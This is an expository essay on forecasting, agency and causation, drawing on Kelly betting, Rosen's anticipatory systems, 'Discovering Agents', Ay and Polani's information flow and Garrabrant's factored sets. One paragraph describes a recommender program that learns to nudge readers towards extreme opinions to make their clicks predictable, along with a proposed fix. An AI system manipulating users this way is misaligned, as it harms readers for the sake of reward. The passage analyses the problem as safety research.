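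She finishes all four steps before the eclipse, so the eclipse cannot affect her choice, though it will determine whether she chose well. Step 2 instead uses a probability she calculated from her data, so if she has misread the map, she acts on the misreading.

### A bet on the outcome

In the three-bit model, the forecast P matches the outcome O 82% of the time. A bettor stakes €1 at even odds on whether O will be 0 or 1. If she guesses, she wins half her bets and gains nothing on average. If she always bets that O will equal P, she wins 82% of her bets and gains an average of €0.82 − €0.18 = €0.64 per bet.

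Her bet is now a copy of P, so its correlation with O is also 0.64. The bet comes before the outcome and does not influence it. Someone who saw only her betting slips could use them to forecast O.

As in the eclipse example, the two interventions show that her bet depends causally on the forecast P but not on the outcome O. If someone sets P by tossing a coin, her bet follows the coin and her winning rate falls to 50%, but O doesn't change. If someone reverses O after she has handed in her slip, the slip stays the same.

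There is a neat link between her winnings and the mutual information of P and O. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how a gambler should bet if she wants her money to grow as fast as possible over many rounds. At even odds she should divide all of it in proportion to the probabilities, with 82% on the outcome that P names and 18% on the other. The winning side doubles, so a correct forecast multiplies her money by 1.64 and a wrong one by 0.36. Her long-run rate of growth, in doublings per round, is

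0.82 · log₂ 1.64 + 0.18 · log₂ 0.36 ≈ 0.32,

which is the mutual information in bits. Her money grows by about 25% a round. If she could see X itself, the rate would be 0.53. In this game a bit of information about the future is worth one doubling, and she gets all of it from the past.

### When the action changes the outcome

The bettor needs only one forecast, because O will come out the same whichever way she bets. Most decisions are harder than that. Give her a lever that she can pull after seeing P, and suppose that pulling it makes the process start from the opposite of X. She no longer bets. She just wants O to be 1, and what she has to know is the chance of that under each action:

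| | She leaves the lever alone | She pulls it |
|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | 82% | 18% |
| P = 0 | 18% | 82% |

The best rule is to leave the lever alone when P is 1 and pull it when P is 0. She then gets what she wants in 82% of rounds, compared with 50% without the lever.

O's actual value depends on what she decides, so she can't start by forecasting it. "O will probably be 1" is true in every round, but only because she compared the two columns. One of her two forecasts is always about something that never happens, just as the man who put his crisps out of reach had forecast a regret he never felt.

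O is 1 in 82% of the rounds in which she pulls the lever, and also in 82% of those in which she doesn't. Her action and the outcome are therefore independent, with a mutual information of 0 bits, even though the action has a large influence on the outcome. In the bet, by contrast, the action was strongly correlated with an outcome that it didn't influence at all. So we can't tell from the correlation between an action and a later event whether the agent is steering that event, which is why the formula for V(a) needs do(a).

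### Purpose and feedback

People have long disagreed about how a future result can explain a present action. Aristotle counted the purpose for which something happens as one of its causes, now called its final cause. Modern scientists mostly dropped final causes, because a future result seems to come too late to cause a present event.

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to make purpose respectable again in a paper called "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". They called an object's behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback, such as a torpedo homing in on a ship. The torpedo uses signals from the ship to detect how far off course it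 is, and turns to reduce the error. It responds only to the present error, so its steering doesn't depend on the ship's future position.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats forecasting as a further refinement of purposeful behaviour. Its example is a cat that chases a mouse by running towards where the mouse is going to be. Suppose the mouse is 4 metres away and runs at 3 metres per second, at right angles to the line between them, while the cat runs at 5 metres per second. A cat that always heads for the mouse's present position catches it after 1.25 seconds. A cat that heads for a spot 3 metres further along the mouse's path catches it there after 1 second. If the mouse turns round halfway, the second cat is heading for a place the mouse will never reach, because the cat has been following its forecast.

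The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition of purpose was far too broad, since almost anything ends up in some definite relation to something else. A boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a wall would count as purposeful. He also pointed out that people pursue things that don't exist and so can't send them signals, as alchemists did when they spent years looking for the philosopher's stone. Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something still in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Both exist at the time of the action, and the belief is a forecast of the kind in step 2.

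His account works well for alchemists and travellers, but it is hard to apply to a plant or a bacterium. Larry Wright, another philosopher, offered a more general one in the early 1970s. On his view, something behaves in a certain way B for the sake of a goal G if

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B happens *because* it tends to bring about G.

Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) gives a similar analysis of body parts. On this analysis, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist as a result of pumping blood.

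Wright replaced the future result with a tendency, which is a fact about the present. The man with the crisps puts the packet out of reach because doing so tends to prevent regret, and this is true even if he later fetches a chair. Rolling tends to bring boulders to walls, but that isn't why a boulder rolls downhill, so the boulder no longer qualifies.

But a tendency can't produce behaviour by itself. Something has to register it, such as the bettor's record of past rounds or, for the heart, natural selection, which preserved the animals whose hearts pumped. The alchemists remain a difficulty for Wright, because nothing they did tended to produce the philosopher's stone. They only believed that it did. We need that forecast to explain their behaviour, and it can do so even though it was wrong.

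### Rosen's anticipatory systems

In *Anticipatory Systems*, first published in 1985, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (2012) defines an anticipatory system, in the strict sense, as one whose present changes depend on future circumstances. He says that scientists routinely refuse to study such systems because they would violate causality. Yet organisms seem to behave like this all the time. Rosen thought this was because they contain models that predict what will happen, and they use these predictions to control what they do now.

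Chrisley's *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems* quotes Rosen's working definition of an anticipatory system, in which the system contains "a predictive model of itself and/or of its environment" and changes its state now according to what the model predicts for a later moment. The change therefore depends on the model rather than on the future itself. In another passage Chrisley quotes, Rosen stresses that the actual stimulus is the prediction, rather than the data used to make it.

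Rosen writes that a predictive model serves "to pull the future into the present", but he adds that a system with a good model behaves *in many ways like* a truly anticipatory one. The resemblance ends when the model is wrong. In her preface to the second edition, his daughter Judith Rosen uses such errors as evidence that organisms rely on models and don't foresee anything. Cues such as the changing length of the day prompt native plants in western New York to begin going dormant in the second half of August. Many of the garden flowers sold there as annuals are really perennials from places without such winters, so they carry no information about frost and keep blooming until the first freeze kills them. Growers exploit the same weakness by imitating the right cues to make poinsettias bloom for Christmas.

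In the same preface, she calls the future as powerful a cause of living things' behaviour as the past. Her flowers are a good argument against this. The coming frost was as certain to reach them as it was to reach the native plants, but it did not affect what they did in September.

Chrisley puts the definition into a formula. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, and let x̂(t+1) be the state that it anticipates for the next moment. Then

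x(t+1) = F( x(t), x̂(t+1) ).

This looks as if something from time t+1 helps to produce the state at t+1. Chrisley points out that every anticipation involves two times, the time it is about and the time at which the system has it. On 23 December someone can anticipate Christmas Day in one way, and on 24 December in another. Writing x̂(t+1 | t) for what the system anticipates at time t gives

x(t+1) = F( x(t), x̂(t+1 | t) ),

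and now everything on the right exists at time t.

Chrisley adds that if a system's actions change what it will later observe, it has to anticipate its own actions too. The woman with the lever is in this position. A complete model of oneself would have to contain a model of that model, and so on without end, but Chrisley sets this regress aside.

Other writers have kept the stricter sense. Nadin (2003), in *Not Everything We Know We Learned*, lists a definition in which a future state defines the system's current state, alongside one based on Rosen's. In one of his examples, a person who is about to be tickled starts laughing before anyone has touched her. She laughs because she sees a hand coming and has been tickled before, and she would laugh even if the other person changed his mind at the last moment. Nadin himself explains the laughter by a learned association, though he also describes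 it as an effect that comes before its cause. Louie's exposition of the theory, *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* (2010), states that anticipatory systems don't violate causality.

Does behaviour that runs ahead of events always need a model? Stepp and Turvey (2010) argue that a direct coupling between an organism and its surroundings can also produce it. The case they develop is anticipating synchronization, which physicists had discovered in systems with time delays. Let x be a leader that follows some rule, x′ = f(x), where x′ is its rate of change. The follower y obeys

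y′(t) = f( y(t) ) + k · ( x(t) − y(t − τ) ).

The follower evolves by the same rule as the leader, plus a correction that compares the leader's present state, x(t), with the follower's state a time τ ago, y(t − τ). The correction is zero when the two are equal, so y(t) = x(t + τ) solves the follower's equation. When this solution is stable, the follower settles into doing what the leader will do τ later.

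A wristwatch can be kept five minutes ahead of a church clock in the same way. Its owner compares what the watch showed five minutes ago with what the clock shows now, and adjusts the watch until the two agree. The watch then shows what the clock will show in five minutes, without anyone using a forecast. This works because both run at the same rate. If the clock stops, the watch will keep going at first and be wrong. Whether such a follower contains a model depends partly on how "model" is defined, since the follower has the leader's rule f built in. But it doesn't list actions or compare their outcomes, so a system can anticipate events without going through the four steps.

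### Planning backwards from a goal

The four steps also become unmanageable quickly. If a plan has five stages with ten options at each, there are 100,000 plans to forecast. Working backward from the goal is often easier. To see the total eclipse, the traveller must be inside the track at half past eight in the evening. To be there, she needs a room or a car nearby, and she must book the room in time. If only two things could bring about each stage, she has to consider 32 chains instead of 100,000.

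*Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a general picture of agents on this idea. When we observe something, we reason from effects to causes. When we read a news article, for example, we infer who wrote it, what events it describes and what led to them. We also reason from effects to causes when we plan, but we start with an effect we want and stop when we reach something we can do. The post compares an agent to a mirror that reflects the past on the side of its observations and the future on the side of its actions. Between the two sides, a forward simulation predicts what will happen while the agent is still deciding.

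The lever shows how planning can be a form of inference. Suppose P is 0, and treat both actions as equally likely to begin with. Now pretend to have learned that O will be 1, and ask which action probably led to it. By Bayes' rule, the answer is

Pr(pull | O = 1) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18) = 82%.

So she should pull the lever. Her reasoning goes from a later event to an earlier one, but she does all of it before she acts. She uses the same forward forecasts from the table, 82% and 18%. She assumed that O would be 1 because she wanted it to be, not because she had learned that it would.

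The post goes further and treats an agent's values as a probability distribution. Let q(o) be a target distribution that gives more probability to outcomes the agent likes better, and set U(o) = log₂ q(o). If p(o) is the distribution that her actions really produce, then her expected utility is

Σ p(o) · log₂ q(o) = −H(p, q),

where H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, the average penalty for outcomes drawn from p when q supplied the probabilities. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing a cross-entropy between the target and the real distribution.

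A commenter pointed out that this wording is misleading, because cross-entropy is not symmetrical. Suppose there are two outcomes, with a target of 80% for the good one and 20% for the bad one. Someone who minimizes H(q, p) makes reality resemble the target, and brings about the good outcome exactly 80% of the time. But an agent who maximizes expected utility minimizes H(p, q), which here is

0.32 · p + 2.32 · (1 − p),

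with p as the chance of the good outcome. This is smallest when p is 1. The agent puts as much probability as she can on the outcome she likes best and doesn't try to match the target at all.

The commenter also claimed that an agent who maximizes the geometric average of her payoffs *would* match the target, but later withdrew the claim. Matching occurs when an agent divides payoffs among outcomes whose probabilities she can't change, as Kelly's gambler does when she splits her money 82 to 18. If she could choose the probabilities instead, she too would put all the probability on the best outcome.

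The correction weakens the main analogy but doesn't refute it. In inference, we want our beliefs to match the evidence, including its uncertainty, while in planning we want to remove as much uncertainty as our actions allow. The post opens by saying that the idea may be a real insight, a probably wrong model or a fake framework. It also acknowledges that a literal mirror would have to be at least as large as the universe, so real agents can only approximate one.

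### A test for agents

Chrisley remarks that a stone doesn't become an anticipatory system because somebody decides to see it as one. A test that doesn't depend on the observer would be useful. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that a system is an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions had different effects.

"Discovering Agents" makes this precise with causal models in which every ordinary variable is paired with a mechanism variable. The ordinary variable records what happens on one occasion, and its mechanism variable records how it depends on the variables that feed into it. In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. The mechanism variables are these two probabilities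 and the mouse's rule for choosing.

If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it heads left, 30%. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side has the same effect. With both changes at once, heading right is best again.

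In a diagram of one round, the arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position and from there to the cheese. Between the mechanism variables they run the other way, from the cheese and the ice to the rule for choosing. Kenton and colleagues say that this closely matches the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's definition of agency as time travel. But the mouse has to find out about the change somehow, so they suggest repeating the game many times with the new settings to let it learn from earlier rounds. The results of those rounds then shape its rule for choosing.

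Kenton and colleagues also test what the agent's goal is. When they cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that going to one side no longer makes cheese more likely, the mouse doesn't adapt to changes in the ice. Its position therefore matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse does adapt to changes in where the cheese is, provided that its choice can still affect whether it gets any, so the cheese is its goal.

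The bettor passes this test, with her winnings as the goal. If the bookmaker announces that wrong bets will win from now on, she starts betting against P and still wins 82% of the time. She would also change her bets if O began to come out as the opposite of X, although her bets have no influence on O. This is consistent with the test, because a change in O changes what a given bet will pay. Kenton and colleagues use a criterion from game theory, called s-reachability, to identify which mechanisms matter to a decision. Roughly, these are the mechanisms that could still affect the agent's payoff once we take into account what she has observed and what she does.

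A printer wired to the instrument, which prints a slip for whatever P indicates, also wins 82% of its bets, and its slips have the same correlation of 0.64 with the outcome as hers. When the bookmaker reverses the rules, the printer fails the test because it prints the same slips as before and loses 82% of the time. Its output contains exactly as much information about the future as the bettor's, so this information can't be what makes her an agent.

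A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails for the same reason, since the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example against an earlier proposal, which identifies agents by how briefly one can describe their behaviour in terms of a goal. That method considers only what a system actually does, and the rock's behaviour is ideal for stopping water.

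Whether a system passes can depend on what we count as part of it. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together pass, because she would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The same is true of the printer and whoever wired it, and of a thermostat and its designer. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by trial and error. A trained program keeps its rule even if its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different rule. They regard this as an insight into simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

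The procedure provably finds the right agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must choose optimally after every change, and the people running the test must be able to change every mechanism in a way the agents notice. When a person and a robot share one goal, the procedure counts them as a single agent. Its answers also depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse seems to want a position for its own sake.

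Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that acts on forecasts of consequences instead of the consequences themselves. A program that recommends articles can earn more clicks by nudging readers towards extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. In an earlier paper, Tom Everitt, a member of the same team, and other colleagues suggested rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader's original opinions, so that changing readers' opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If its builders fitted it to the clicks of past users, it reflects how recommendations changed those users' opinions. If those users had reacted differently, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the program would have learned to recommend different articles. The program therefore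 still adapts to its influence on readers, through forecasts based on the consequences of earlier recommendations.

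## Whether information flows backwards

Hydrologists trace where a river's water goes by adding dye and looking for it downstream. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, propose a similar test for information. They point out that mutual information can't measure flow, because two parts of a system may share information only through a common past. To measure a flow, we have to change one part from outside and see whether the other changes too.

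Step 4 of the argument says that the future in some sense affects the present. If that means that information flows back from the outcome to the forecast, this is the right test for it. Ay and Polani's formula is the one for mutual information with interventions in place of observations:

I(A → B) = Σ Pr(a) · Pr(b | do(a)) · log₂ [ Pr(b | do(a)) / Pr*(b) ]

The sum covers every pair of values a of A and b of B. Pr*(b) is the average chance of b when somebody sets A by hand, choosing each value as often as it normally occurs. If b is equally likely whichever value they choose, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so no information flows from A to B.

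In the three-bit model, the forecast P and the outcome O share 0.32 bits. If somebody sets O after the forecaster has announced P, P is 1 in half of all rounds whether they set O to 1 or 0, so the flow from O to P is 0 bits. The flow from P to O is also 0, because changing the announcement doesn't change the outcome. The present state X affects both, and the flow from X to each is 0.53 bits.

Now suppose a clerk records O after it happens but gets it wrong in 18% of rounds. His record R matches the outcome as often as the forecast does. But if somebody changes O before he looks, his record changes too.

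| | Bits shared with the outcome | Flow from the outcome | Flow to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast P | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk's record R | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Present state X | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

Someone given a long list of forecasts and outcomes, and another of records and outcomes, couldn't tell which was which without knowing when the forecasts and records were written. Even exact times don't always show whether one thing influences another. Ay and Polani describe two processes that we can picture as a pair of lamps, one on and one off, that swap states every second. Each lamp may be copying the other's state from a second earlier, or each may be switching itself on and off, and the two arrangements look the same. Transfer entropy, a popular measure of information flow that relies on observation alone, is 0 for both. If we switch one lamp by hand, the other follows a second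 later in the first arrangement but not in the second. Ay and Polani's measure gives 1 bit for the first and 0 for the second.

A flow of 0 bits doesn't rule out an influence, though. The woman with the lever affects O in every round, but if somebody pulls the lever at random, O still equals 1 half the time, because X equals 1 half the time. Her influence shows up only if we hold X fixed, which gives a flow of about 0.21 bits from her action to O. Ay and Polani prove that, whatever else we hold fixed, a flow above zero requires a chain of causal arrows from one variable to the other. The three-bit model has no such chain from O to P, so O has no hidden influence on P.

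We assumed that no information flows backwards when we left the arrow from O to P out of the model, but we can test whether the model fits a real forecaster. After she announces P, we toss a coin and reverse O if it lands heads. If her forecast drew on the outcome itself, it would still match the final outcome more than half the time. If it drew only on X, it would match in exactly half of all rounds. The clerk, who looks at the outcome after the coin toss, would still be right 82% of the time.

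### Why nobody has a photograph of next week

In *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, Wolpert and Kipper (2024) ask why we know so much more about the past than about the future when the fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. They define "memory" broadly, as any physical system whose present state carries information about the rest of the world at another time, earlier or later. Under this definition, a forecast could be a memory of the future.

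They find that real memories work in two main ways. Photographic film is an example of the first. It starts out blank, so when we see an image on it, we can infer what light has reached it since. Footprints on a beach work the same way, because the last high tide left the sand smooth. In both cases, we have to know what state the memory was in before the event.

We know this about the beach because the tide smooths the sand whatever was there before. Wolpert and Kipper argue that such a process relies on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase. Smoothing makes the pattern on the sand more orderly but increases the total entropy of the beach and the waves. Similarly, wiping a flash drive sets every bit to zero, the most orderly state, but increases the total entropy of the drive and its electronics. Because the second law works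 in only one direction in time, memories that depend on it do too.

We also know that tonight's tide will smooth the beach again. But this afternoon's footprints aren't a record of tonight, because the tide will erase any pattern, and the current one gives no clue to what will happen before the tide comes in.

The second kind of memory works like a computer program. If we know its present state, something about the present state of its surroundings, and the rule by which they change, we can calculate forwards or backwards in time. Wolpert and Kipper put climate predictions in this group. Eclipse calculations also work in both directions, so NASA's catalogue can list past eclipses as well as future ones.

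Wolpert and Kipper give an example very close to the eclipse forecast. Telescope photographs of the planets record where the planets were at the time, and astronomers can use them to calculate where the planets will be next year. This may make the photographs look like records of the future, but Wolpert and Kipper call that a red herring.

A calculation of this kind has to account for everything that might interfere, while a record only has to survive. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024) makes this comparison for weather. Forecasts take enormous amounts of computing, but someone with little training can write down today's weather, and the note can last for thousands of years.

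Physicists and philosophers disagree about what explains the difference. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer trace it to the very low entropy of the early universe. One of Albert's examples is a half-melted block of ice, which was probably less melted a few minutes ago. Wolpert and Kipper reply that this explanation works only for things whose entropy is increasing. The entropy of a weather system stays roughly constant, yet we know far more about the weather five weeks ago than about the weather five weeks from now. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* takes the direction of causation as basic and derives both the second law and the one-sidedness of records from it in a toy model. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, warn that arguments in this area easily become circular.

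All the examples Wolpert and Kipper know of memory of the photographic kind need the second law, but they haven't proved that every such memory does. They think human memory is probably of this kind too, though nobody yet knows in much detail how the brain stores information. For step 4, which explanation is right matters less than the fact that forecasts and records form differently. If a forecast were a message from the outcome, it ought to behave like the clerk's record.

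### The open window and the healthy crisps

Critics of the time-travel phrase reach the same conclusion with household examples. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a cold room, the room may well be at 20 degrees an hour later. The thermostat turns the heater on because the room is currently colder than the setting, not because of the temperature the room will reach later. If someone has left a window open on a freezing night, the heater may run until morning without the room ever reaching 20 degrees, but the thermostat does the same thing during the first hour in either case. One critic questions whether such a system should be called a time machine, since an open window can make it fail.

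A thermostat makes no forecasts, so this example alone doesn't settle the question for agents that do. But the critics make a similar argument about people, who act on what they currently expect their actions to cause. If something they don't know about will make their plan fail, they carry it out anyway.

Another critic tests the man with the crisps by changing one thing at a time. If the second packet is a new, healthy kind that wouldn't make him feel bad, but he doesn't know this, he still puts it out of reach. If someone who has always enjoyed crisps and never felt bad afterwards gets a spoiled packet, she still eats it. Changing what would happen later doesn't affect what either person does, but changing their past experience of crisps does.

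Over time, the man might try the healthy crisps and change his habits. Agents pass the test in "Discovering Agents" in the same way, by learning from earlier rounds that their actions have new effects.

The same critic wonders whether perfect predictions would make the two accounts indistinguishable. They would to an observer, because if both error rates in the three-bit model were zero, P and O would always agree, sharing a full bit, and no list of results could show which depended on which. But the flow from O to P would still be 0 bits. In Ay and Polani's example of this, two variables copy a third and share 1 bit, but no information flows between them. The intervention is therefore more necessary when predictions are perfect, because nothing else can distinguish the two accounts.

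Some critics argue from mistakes instead. If agents acted on the future itself, they say, nobody would die in an accident or lose money on the stock market. A trading program with a bug acts on the bug, not on tomorrow's prices. Such mistakes rule out perfect access to the future, but this argument is weaker than the one about crisps because mistakes are compatible with causal influence. For example, the clerk is wrong in 18% of rounds, even though what he writes depends on what happened.

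The defenders agree that the man's expectation is a rough guess from past experience and that he doesn't see the future directly. But they argue that his thinking builds an approximation, in the present, of the causal structure of what lies ahead, so he can act differently depending on what is there. In this way, they say, the logical shape of the future affects the present, but only as far as he can predict it.

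This seems an accurate description of how forecasting works, but it is unclear what "depending on what is there" means. The man would act differently if his map were different, but not if only the packet were different.

People often notice a difference between what they expected and what happened. The woman who eats the spoiled crisps notices it within hours. This counts against another defence, that an agent can deal with the future only through its own conception of it, so from the inside there is no difference between the two.

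### Another kind of before

A more ambitious version of the claim uses logical time instead of ordinary time. It holds that facts also have a logical order, which depends on what is settled or computed first and may differ from their order on the clock. Some decision theorists want such an order partly because of Newcomb's problem, where somebody predicts a choice before the chooser makes it.

In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview, Filan illustrates the difficulty with a game of Go. A player pictures the result of a move, her picture leads her to make the move, and the move leads to the result. If we also treat her picture as a simplified version of the result, it seems natural to draw an arrow from the result to the picture. The arrows then form a circle, which the usual mathematics of causation doesn't allow.

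Garrabrant responds by reversing that last arrow. He thinks a coarse description should come no later than a more detailed description of the same thing. The player's outline of the result then comes first, her move second, and the full result third. If he is right, there is a defensible sense in which something about the consequence comes before the action.

The weak point is that her outline is a guess and may disagree with the game, which a true summary never does. Filan raises this in the interview, and Garrabrant concedes that if the model is only "a noisy approximation of what actually happens", there may be no arrow. He adds that people never analyse anything in full detail, and that in a sufficiently high-level description, two calculators doing the same sum determine each other's answers, even though in reality one could break down. Whether a forecast comes before its outcome therefore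 depends on how much noise the description includes, and we can work out exactly how.

### Where causal graphs break down

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Ideally, it also shows exactly which variables are independent of each other once we know certain others. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why a graph usually can't do this when some variables determine others.

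Their example is a set of numbers, the average of those numbers, and a third quantity equal to the average plus noise. Suppose a manager has thermometers in ten offices, and her cooling bill depends on the average reading plus some unrelated charges. Once we know the average, we learn nothing more about the bill from the ten readings. The reverse is also true, since we can calculate the average from the readings. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the bill is unrelated to both the readings and the average. But it is related to them, so no causal graph can represent the situation correctly.

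The three-bit model has the same problem if the forecaster's instrument is perfect, because P then always equals X. Once we know either one, learning the other adds no information about O, and we can't determine from the probabilities alone which of the two O depends on.

Garrabrant thinks this is not a real question. He tells Filan that a variable is nothing more than its information content, so if two variables are copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on. Anyone who defines causes by interventions will disagree, because X is the state of the world and P is a number on a display. Somebody could paint over the display without changing X, and O would be the same as before.

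### Histories and structural time

Factored space models start from a list of independent sources of variation, such as coin tosses, instead of arrows. They treat everything else as determined by those sources. A possible world consists of one outcome for each source.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of sources that determines its value. Suppose we toss two coins and ask whether they match. The history of the first coin's result is just the first coin. The history of whether they match is both coins, because neither coin alone determines the answer.

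Garrabrant and colleagues use histories to define an order, which they call structural time. A is before B if

history of A ⊆ history of B,

meaning that every source A depends on is also a source that B depends on. A is *strictly* before B if B depends on at least one further source as well. So the first coin's result is strictly before the answer to whether the coins match. If somebody reveals the sources one at a time, in any order, we will always be able to work out A by the time we can work out B.

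Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no source in common. When two fair coins are flipped, the first coin's result is statistically independent of whether the coins match, since they match half the time either way. But this depends on the coins being fair. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the coins match slightly more often when the first one lands heads. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for *every* choice of the sources' probabilities.

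Structural time sometimes agrees with the clock. Garrabrant's slides *Finite Factored Sets*, on an earlier version of the theory, give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their neighbours. The sources are the cells of the starting grid. A cell's history is a block of 9 starting cells after one step and 25 after two. A cell at step 1 is therefore before the same cell and its immediate neighbours at step 2. It is neither before nor after cells further away at step 2, because its effects have not had time to reach them.

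But structural time can also differ from clock time. Any sources that determine ten temperature readings also determine their average, so in structural time the average never comes after the readings, even if nobody calculates it until the following year. This is the formal counterpart of Garrabrant's idea that coarse descriptions come no later than detailed ones.

### Four versions of the three-bit model

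*Factored Space Models* doesn't discuss forecasts, but we can apply its definitions to them. The three-bit model has up to three sources: the present state X, the instrument's error, and the later flip that makes the outcome differ from X. We leave out the error if the instrument is perfect and the flip if it can't happen, which gives four versions of the model.

| What is noisy | History of the forecast P | History of the outcome O | Order in structural time |
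|---|---|---|---|
| Both | X, instrument error | X, flip | neither is before the other |
| Only the outcome | X | X, flip | forecast strictly before outcome |
| Neither | X | X | simultaneous |
| Only the forecast | X, instrument error | X | outcome strictly before forecast |

Real forecasts are nearly always of the first kind, with some error in the measurement and some chance of a later surprise, so the forecast and the outcome have no order. This fits Garrabrant's concession about noisy models. The size of the errors makes no difference, because even an instrument that fails once in a billion readings adds a source to the history of P.

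We can remove small errors by asking for less detail, as with the two calculators. Astronomers might get the time of the eclipse wrong by a second, but not the day. If we treat the date in their forecast as free of error, it depends only on the motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. What a visitor in Soria saw that evening depended on those motions and on the clouds. The date in the forecast is therefore strictly before what she saw, in structural time as well as on the calendar.

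The last row sounds the most like time travel. If nothing can disturb an eclipse but an almanac may contain a misprint, the eclipse depends only on the motions in the sky, while the printed date depends on those motions and on the printer. So the eclipse is before the almanac that forecast it, even if the almanac came out ten years earlier.

X does not come after the forecast or the outcome in any of the four versions. The defenders say that a shared pattern comes before both. In the three-bit model, the present state of the world does come before both, and it is also earlier in time.

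In this theory, changing something means changing a source. The undisturbed eclipse has no source of its own, so changing it requires changing the motions in the sky, which would also change the almanac. The last row therefore supports only the weak reading of step 4, the one about an eclipse due in September, and doesn't show that the outcome affects the forecast.

For the stronger reading, we would have to change the eclipse while leaving the earlier sky alone, for example by knocking the Moon off course on the last night. To model that possibility, we have to add a source that belongs to the history of the eclipse but not to that of the almanac, which is already printed. The eclipse then no longer comes before the almanac in structural time. More generally, if something could still interfere with an outcome after somebody has forecast it, the outcome depends on a source that the forecast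 doesn't, so it can't come before the forecast in structural time.

### Reading the order from data

Garrabrant also proposes a way to find the order from statistics alone. For two variables X and Y, each 0 or 1, X is before Y if X is independent of whether the two match and that independence isn't a coincidence.

To try this on the three-bit model, we have to bias X slightly, so let it equal 1 in 60% of rounds. If only the outcome is noisy, the forecast is right 90% of the time, whether it is 0 or 1. But the outcome matches the forecast in 93% of the rounds where O is 1 and in 86% of those where O is 0. The forecast passes the test and the outcome doesn't, so the forecast comes before the outcome, as in the table. If only the forecast is noisy, the results reverse. If both are noisy, neither variable passes, and the test gives no order.

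If X were fair, both variables would pass in all of these cases, so each would have to be strictly before the other, which is impossible. Garrabrant tells Filan that probabilities like one half produce such coincidences, and that his framework, like the standard theory of causal graphs, assumes they don't occur.

The test works as intended, but it doesn't distinguish forecasts from records. A clerk might record outcomes with a 10% error rate that is the same for every outcome. The resulting statistics would match those of a forecaster whose instrument has a 10% error rate and whose predicted outcome nothing can flip. The test puts the outcome first in both cases, even though changing the outcome by hand would change the clerk's note but not the forecast.

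### Calculations and actions

Structural time is less informative about pure calculations, although the idea of logical time was meant for them. The millionth decimal of pi doesn't depend on any source of variation, so its history is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the digit comes before everything else. The same is true of the forecaster's answer and the printout next door, if neither machine can break down. Structural time therefore doesn't rank a short calculation ahead of a long one, or the value of the function ahead of the programs that compute it, as talk of subjunctive dependence might suggest. Garrabrant's slides list "Logical Causality from Logical Induction" under applications, future work and speculation, so this part of the theory has yet to be developed.

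Another difficulty appears when the agent acts on her forecast. The woman with the lever leaves it alone when P is 1 and pulls it when P is 0. She therefore gets the 1 she wants unless the instrument errs or the later flip occurs. If both happen, they cancel out. The outcome's history consists of the instrument's error and the later flip. It no longer includes X, because her action compensates for X. The history of her action consists of X and the instrument's error. Neither history contains the other, so her action is not before the outcome in structural time, even though it helps to bring the outcome about.

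A different list of sources avoids this. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space model. Each variable gets its own sources, one for every combination of values its direct causes can take. They prove that one variable is then strictly before another exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. The lever now comes before the outcome, as it should. But this method also gives the forecast and the outcome separate sources in all four versions of the original model, including those without noise, so neither is before the other.

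With the lever, the recipe puts the forecast first, the action second and the outcome third. Garrabrant wanted this order for the game of Go, and it is also the chronological order.

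## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The Moon's shadow would have crossed Spain in the same place whatever the newspapers had printed, but voters, drivers and investors read forecasts and react to them.

Suppose the forecaster in the three-bit model announces P in public, and in a random half of all rounds the people who hear it make it come true, so that O equals P. In the other half, O comes from X as before. Her forecast now matches the outcome in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 91% of rounds, up from 82%, and the mutual information between P and O rises from 0.32 to 0.56 bits.

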